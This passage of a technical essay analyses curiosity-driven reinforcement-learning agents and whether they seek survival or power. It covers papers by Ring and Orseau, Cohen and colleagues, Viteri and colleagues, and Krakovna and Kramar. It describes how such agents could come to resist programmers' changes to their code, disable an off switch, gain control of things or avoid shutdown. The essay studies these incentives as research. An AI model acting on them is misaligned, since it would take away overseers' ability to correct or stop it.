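If the environment can also read and change the agent's code, the agent can in effect die. Under simplified conditions, the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, because it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step and only needs to keep running.

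The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because it must keep choosing its actions intelligently to learn. But staying intact doesn't teach it anything by itself, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it is not just a survival agent. They add that a pure survival agent will stop exploring in some environments.

This supports the idea that a curious agent would try to survive as a means to an end. The same incentive would give it a reason to resist a programmer's changes to its code if they would make it learn less. However, Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. To argue that the knowledge-seeker is not a survival agent, they instead analyse a related agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever an observation surprises it.

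### When survival stops being worth it

How strongly a curious agent protects itself depends on how much reward it still expects to receive. Two short calculations, which are not from any paper, show how this can change.

Suppose a robot earns one point per bit of information, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It has three sealed notes, each containing one bit, and can open one per step. It can also go through a door to read a fourth bit, but half the time it is destroyed just after reading it. If the robot opens the notes first and the door last, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 3.44. If it starts with the door, it earns 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 2.22 on average.

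The robot therefore leaves the door until last. Once it has read every note, it has no more reward to lose, so it goes through, and it would do so even if the door were certain to destroy it.

A count bonus never reaches zero, but it leads to a similar result. Suppose the robot can stay in a familiar room, where each step counts as another visit, or enter an unvisited room that destroys it on arrival. Entering earns a bonus of 1 and then nothing. If the next bonus in the familiar room is b, waiting one step and then entering is worth b + γ, so waiting is better than entering at once if b > 1 − γ.

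At γ = 0.99, the robot stays until its bonus has fallen to 0.01, on the ten-thousandth visit. After that, entering the fatal room is optimal. At γ = 0.999, this takes a million visits. The earlier conclusion that a count bonus always favours staying on depended on a switched-off agent earning nothing, but here the robot receives one last bonus for a state it has never seen.

Both robots behave cautiously at first and recklessly later, even though their reward formulas never change. A task reward could prevent this if the robots always stood to lose some of it by being reckless.

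### Agents that have to try everything

Most reinforcement learning also involves a task reward, and the difficulty is then deciding how much to explore. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied asymptotically optimal agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. For such an agent, in any computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best that any policy could achieve from the same position shrinks to zero over time. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet this standard, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

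The guarantee forces the agent to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a certain button five times and will never press it again. Another computable environment looks the same so far, but a sixth press there leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent would not press the button in that environment either, so it would miss the reward. An agent with the guarantee must therefore press the button a sixth time, then a seventh, and so on without end.

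Cohen and colleagues prove this for any computable plan of any fixed length, starting from any recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. They assume the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that already had such a reward would have no reason to look for a better one.

If one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, the agent survives 10,000 attempts in at most about one in 22,000 cases. It can avoid eventual destruction only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare this to a mental hospital that keeps pens away from patients. Someone with no means of hurting themselves has usually lost many other abilities too.

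The theorem covers any event, not just the agent's destruction, so the event could be the agent disabling its off switch. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The theorem therefore doesn't show that exploring agents are harmless because they die early. An agent that tries everything will also try to gain control of things, unless it is destroyed or incapacitated first.

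A slightly weaker version holds for agents whose performance only has to approach the optimum on average over time. Cohen and colleagues also find that three existing designs all end up destroyed or incapacitated, even without the assumption about near-maximal reward. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts that maximise expected information gain. BayesExp begins a burst when the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Exploration becomes rarer as less remains to be learned, but never stops for good.

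This is consistent with the finding by Orseau and colleagues that an information-seeking agent avoids traps. Their agent has no outside reward, so the imaginary environment with endless reward after one more press does not especially attract it. BayesExp and Inq must also perform well on an outside reward, so the trap theorems do not cover a pure curiosity maximiser. Such an agent has a reason to avoid a trap if it believes the trap would end its learning, but it may enter one that it doesn't recognise.

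An agent that only maximises expected reward under its prior may also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons and γ = 0.9. Button 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Button 1 gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability one half to this change never happening. The values below are averages per step, with later steps weighted less.

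- At the start, trying button 1 once and then switching to whichever button is better is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it.
- If button 1 still pays nothing at step 100, the agent is 102/103 sure that it never will. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

An information-gain bonus changes this result, by an argument that is not in the paper. If information is the only reward, the agent should press button 1 at every step until a press succeeds, because button 0 teaches it nothing and a failed press does not reduce its reward. The agent with a task reward stops because exploring can reduce that reward, which a pure curiosity agent ignores. Repeated pressing is harmless with two buttons, but less so if each press also carries a small risk to something the agent's reward leaves out.

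Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to hand control to a mentor when it expects more information gain from watching the mentor act. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, and it relies on a mentor who doesn't take catastrophic actions. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, Mentee did better than both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

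### The alarm environment

An agent can avoid traps and still learn less than it could have. Viteri and colleagues built an environment in which several curiosity rewards make it optimal to skip the most informative action.

A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings at all, with probability one half each. When the machine starts, the agent has to choose one of two permanent modes:

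- **Inspection** reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring. The display is then dead for good.
- **Play** doesn't answer that question, but it keeps the display working. From then on, the agent's choice between two play buttons sets the digit on the display, and a fair coin toss sets the colour.

After the start, the agent alternately observes the display and the alarm, which it can hear in both modes. It already knows how the display works, so watching the display teaches it nothing about the world.

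Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether the record from one can be used to fake the record from another. Someone with the inspecting agent's record could fake the playing agent's by copying the alarm observations and tossing coins for the colours. The reverse is impossible because the alarm might still ring however long it has been silent, so nobody can work out from the playing agent's record what answer inspection gave at the start. Even the best reconstruction relies on a guess, and is wrong half the time in at least one possible world.

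This is the choice that each reward makes optimal:

| Reward | Mode | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, 64 steps or more | Play | The display keeps producing varied observations |
| Surprise (−log₂ of the forecast), γ below 1 | Play | Each coloured digit contains a fresh coin toss |
| Empowerment, long-run average or γ below 1 | Play | The buttons still change the display |
| Information gain, γ below 1 | Inspection | The answer arrives at once |
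| Squared change in belief, γ below 1 | Inspection | The same |
| Absolute change in belief, γ below 1 or no discounting | Inspection | The same |

The first few steps show how surprise and information gain differ. At the start, both modes yield 2 bits of surprise on average. At the first display step, inspection earns nothing and play earns 1 bit for the coin toss. At the first alarm step, inspection earns an average of 0.5 bits and play earns about 0.81. After three observations, play is ahead by 1.31 bits, and it gains 1 more bit at every later display step.

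An information-gain bonus gives no reward for the coin tosses. Inspection yields 1 bit at the start and 0.5 at the first alarm step, while play yields only 0.81. The undiscounted totals eventually tie, but at any discount rate between 0 and 1, getting the answer sooner is worth more.

Inspection leads to almost nothing but zeros. Over 10,000 steps, its count bonus totals at most about 201, compared with about 337 for always pressing the second play button (calculated here from the paper's formula). The extra reward comes from colours and digits whose rule the agent already knew.

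Empowerment instead favours play because it rewards the agent for keeping the display responsive, whether or not the agent has anything to learn from it. Viteri and colleagues measure empowerment as how much a sequence of actions, chosen in advance, can influence the last observation. The agent has 1 bit of influence over a working display, because it can choose between two digits, and none over a dead one. It can't affect the alarm in either mode, so play averages half a bit per step.

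They also tested three rewards in separate environments where one opening action reveals an unknown bit:

- The maximum occupancy principle rewards randomness in both the agent's actions and their results. The best policy reads the bit only a third of the time.
- A reward for spreading visits across states makes the agent choose a random, uninformative state every time.
- A reward for developing distinguishable skills leads the agent to read the bit at most half the time.

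### More information, less control

Viteri and colleagues measure the information an agent acquires, which is different from its power. In the alarm environment, the two conflict.

A simple count, which is not in the paper, shows this. Over ten later display steps, an agent in play mode can produce any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of digits. An agent in inspection mode always gets ten zeros, which the playing agent can also produce. So if each sequence has a different utility, play is better in 1,023 of every 1,024 members of the orbit and equally good in the remaining one. An agent that maximises discounted information gain nevertheless chooses inspection and permanently gives up control of the display.

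This is a counterexample to the idea that curiosity always favours keeping options open. The count bonus and the surprise reward favour the mode with more options here only because that mode is also more varied. If a dead display showed random colours and a working one showed none, both would give an agent a reason to prefer the dead display.

Information can also be useless without control. Suppose an agent has to show a 1 on the display if the alarm will ring at some point and a 0 if it won't. After inspection, the agent knows the answer but can show only a 0. In play mode, it can show either digit but doesn't know which is right. Either way, it succeeds half the time at the first display step.

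In another example from the same paper, four bits are unknown to the agent, giving sixteen equally likely worlds. One opening action, Full, reveals all four bits at once. The other, Partial, reveals the first three over three steps and never the fourth. Later actions have no effect, so neither choice leaves the agent with more control.

| Reward | Full | Partial, no discounting | Partial, γ = 0.9 |
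|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 | 2.71 |
| Squared change in belief | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Hellinger change in belief | 1.5 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Absolute change in belief | 1.88 | 3 | 2.71 |

The agent can earn more by learning fewer bits if it learns them one at a time. Each bit that halves the number of possible worlds moves half of the probability from the eliminated worlds to the surviving ones, for a total absolute change of 1, so three bits in a row earn 3. When four bits arrive together, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and each of the other fifteen falls from 1/16 to 0, which earns only 15/16 + 15/16 ≈ 1.88.

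The Hellinger reward, which squares the changes in the square roots of the probabilities, has the same fault. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing either the absolute or the Hellinger reward prefers Partial at every discount rate from 0.9 upwards. By their formulas, this preference begins at about γ = 0.56 for the absolute reward and 0.85 for the Hellinger reward. Below those rates, the delay in receiving the second and third bits matters more.

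Agents that maximize information gain or the squared-change reward choose Full at every discount rate. More generally, if there are finitely many possible worlds and each has positive prior probability, a policy that acquires strictly more information always gets a higher undiscounted total of either reward. This guarantee does not cover the alarm environment, because it has infinitely many possible delays.

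Whether a curious agent chooses knowledge or control therefore depends on both the bonus and the environment. In the alarm environment, a designer could change that choice just by replacing information gain with surprise, even though both count as curiosity.

### Curiosity in Atari games

All these results describe optimal policies. Viteri and colleagues state explicitly that they make no claim about what an agent would do during training.

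Evidence on trained agents is older and less precise. In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including Atari games. The agents' only reward was the error in predicting features of the next observation. The experimenters also withheld the signal that a game had ended, so death only led to the opening of a new game. An agent that has seen the opening many times predicts it well and earns little reward there, so it has a reason to stay alive.

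Many agents made good progress in the games even though they received no reward for it. This is the evidence for Turner and colleagues' remark that staying alive helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as score points. But the agents avoided death because of what came after it. If each death had led to an unpredictable new scene, the same bonus could have rewarded dying. Game designers also tend to put new scenery where a successful player will find it, so curiosity and success overlap more than they might elsewhere. Burda and colleagues found that prediction error is a poor guide in highly random environments.

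*Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) reports that neural networks trained on a mixture of task rewards and intrinsic rewards learned to actively search for information and use what they found. Training can therefore produce behaviour that resembles the theory, but this result leaves open whether such agents would protect their ability to keep learning.

### Whether training optimises the recast reward

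An agent that is optimal for the recast reward accounts for how each visit will change its later bonuses. Standard training methods don't calculate this. They estimate the value of actions from bonuses the agent has already received, and bonuses shrink as training goes on.

The difference can determine whether the agent keeps its options open. For another illustrative calculation, suppose a robot has to make an irreversible choice between two places. One is a sealed cell that it has never entered. The other is a wing with ten rooms, which it has visited once each and can move between freely. Every step in a room counts as a visit, and γ is 0.99.

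| | Sealed cell | Ten rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Value if today's bonuses lasted forever | 100 | 71 |
| Actual discounted total of bonuses | 16 | 38 |

If the robot plans as though today's bonuses were permanent, it locks itself in the cell, because the first visit there gives a bonus of 1 and a visit to any other room gives only 0.71. If it takes into account that bonuses shrink with repeated visits, it chooses the wing, where it can spread its visits over ten rooms so that the bonuses fall more slowly.

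Real training usually falls between the two. The robot restarts many times, so its value estimates mix bonuses from before and after they shrank. If its input includes the visit counts, as in SOFE, the robot can learn how bonuses decline, but it may not. The theorems on optimal policies describe the second robot, and their conclusions may not hold for the first even when the augmented process meets every condition.

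Bayes-adaptive agents come closer to the second robot because they plan for changes in their own beliefs. There are usually too many possible histories to plan exactly, so practical versions approximate.

Meta-learning can lead to similar behaviour without explicit planning. Training adjusts a network with memory, across many different environments, to increase its total reward over a whole lifetime. If each lifetime offers the choice between the cell and the wing, networks collect 16 in the cell and 38 in the wing, so training favours the wing. This requires the bonus to depend on the records from the current lifetime. If the counts carry over between lifetimes, the network's memory doesn't contain enough information to predict what a visit will earn.

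This suggests that the theorems will describe curious agents more accurately as those agents get better at predicting their own learning. Experiments with simple bonus methods could therefore underestimate how much a more capable curious agent would value its options.

Turner's earlier objection, that a reward need not become the trained agent's goal, applies even to a network trained on the correct lifetime total. For example, a curiosity bonus could reinforce a habit of opening doors because new things were usually behind them. The habit could continue after the bonus has shrunk to almost nothing or the developers have removed it. Such an agent's response to an off switch would then depend on its habits, and the bonus formula would be only indirect evidence of that response.

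In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar tried to connect the theorems to trained agents. They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown if it has the choice in a new situation.

For curiosity, the choice of state matters again. If the state includes the full history, every state after training is new, so the training rewards don't directly limit what the agent values there. "Learn as much as possible", "open doors" and "learn until step one million, then stop" could all fit the same training record. Treating these goals as equally likely would bring back the problem of counting every permutation. A network is more likely to learn some of them than others, but we can't tell which from the bonus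 formula.
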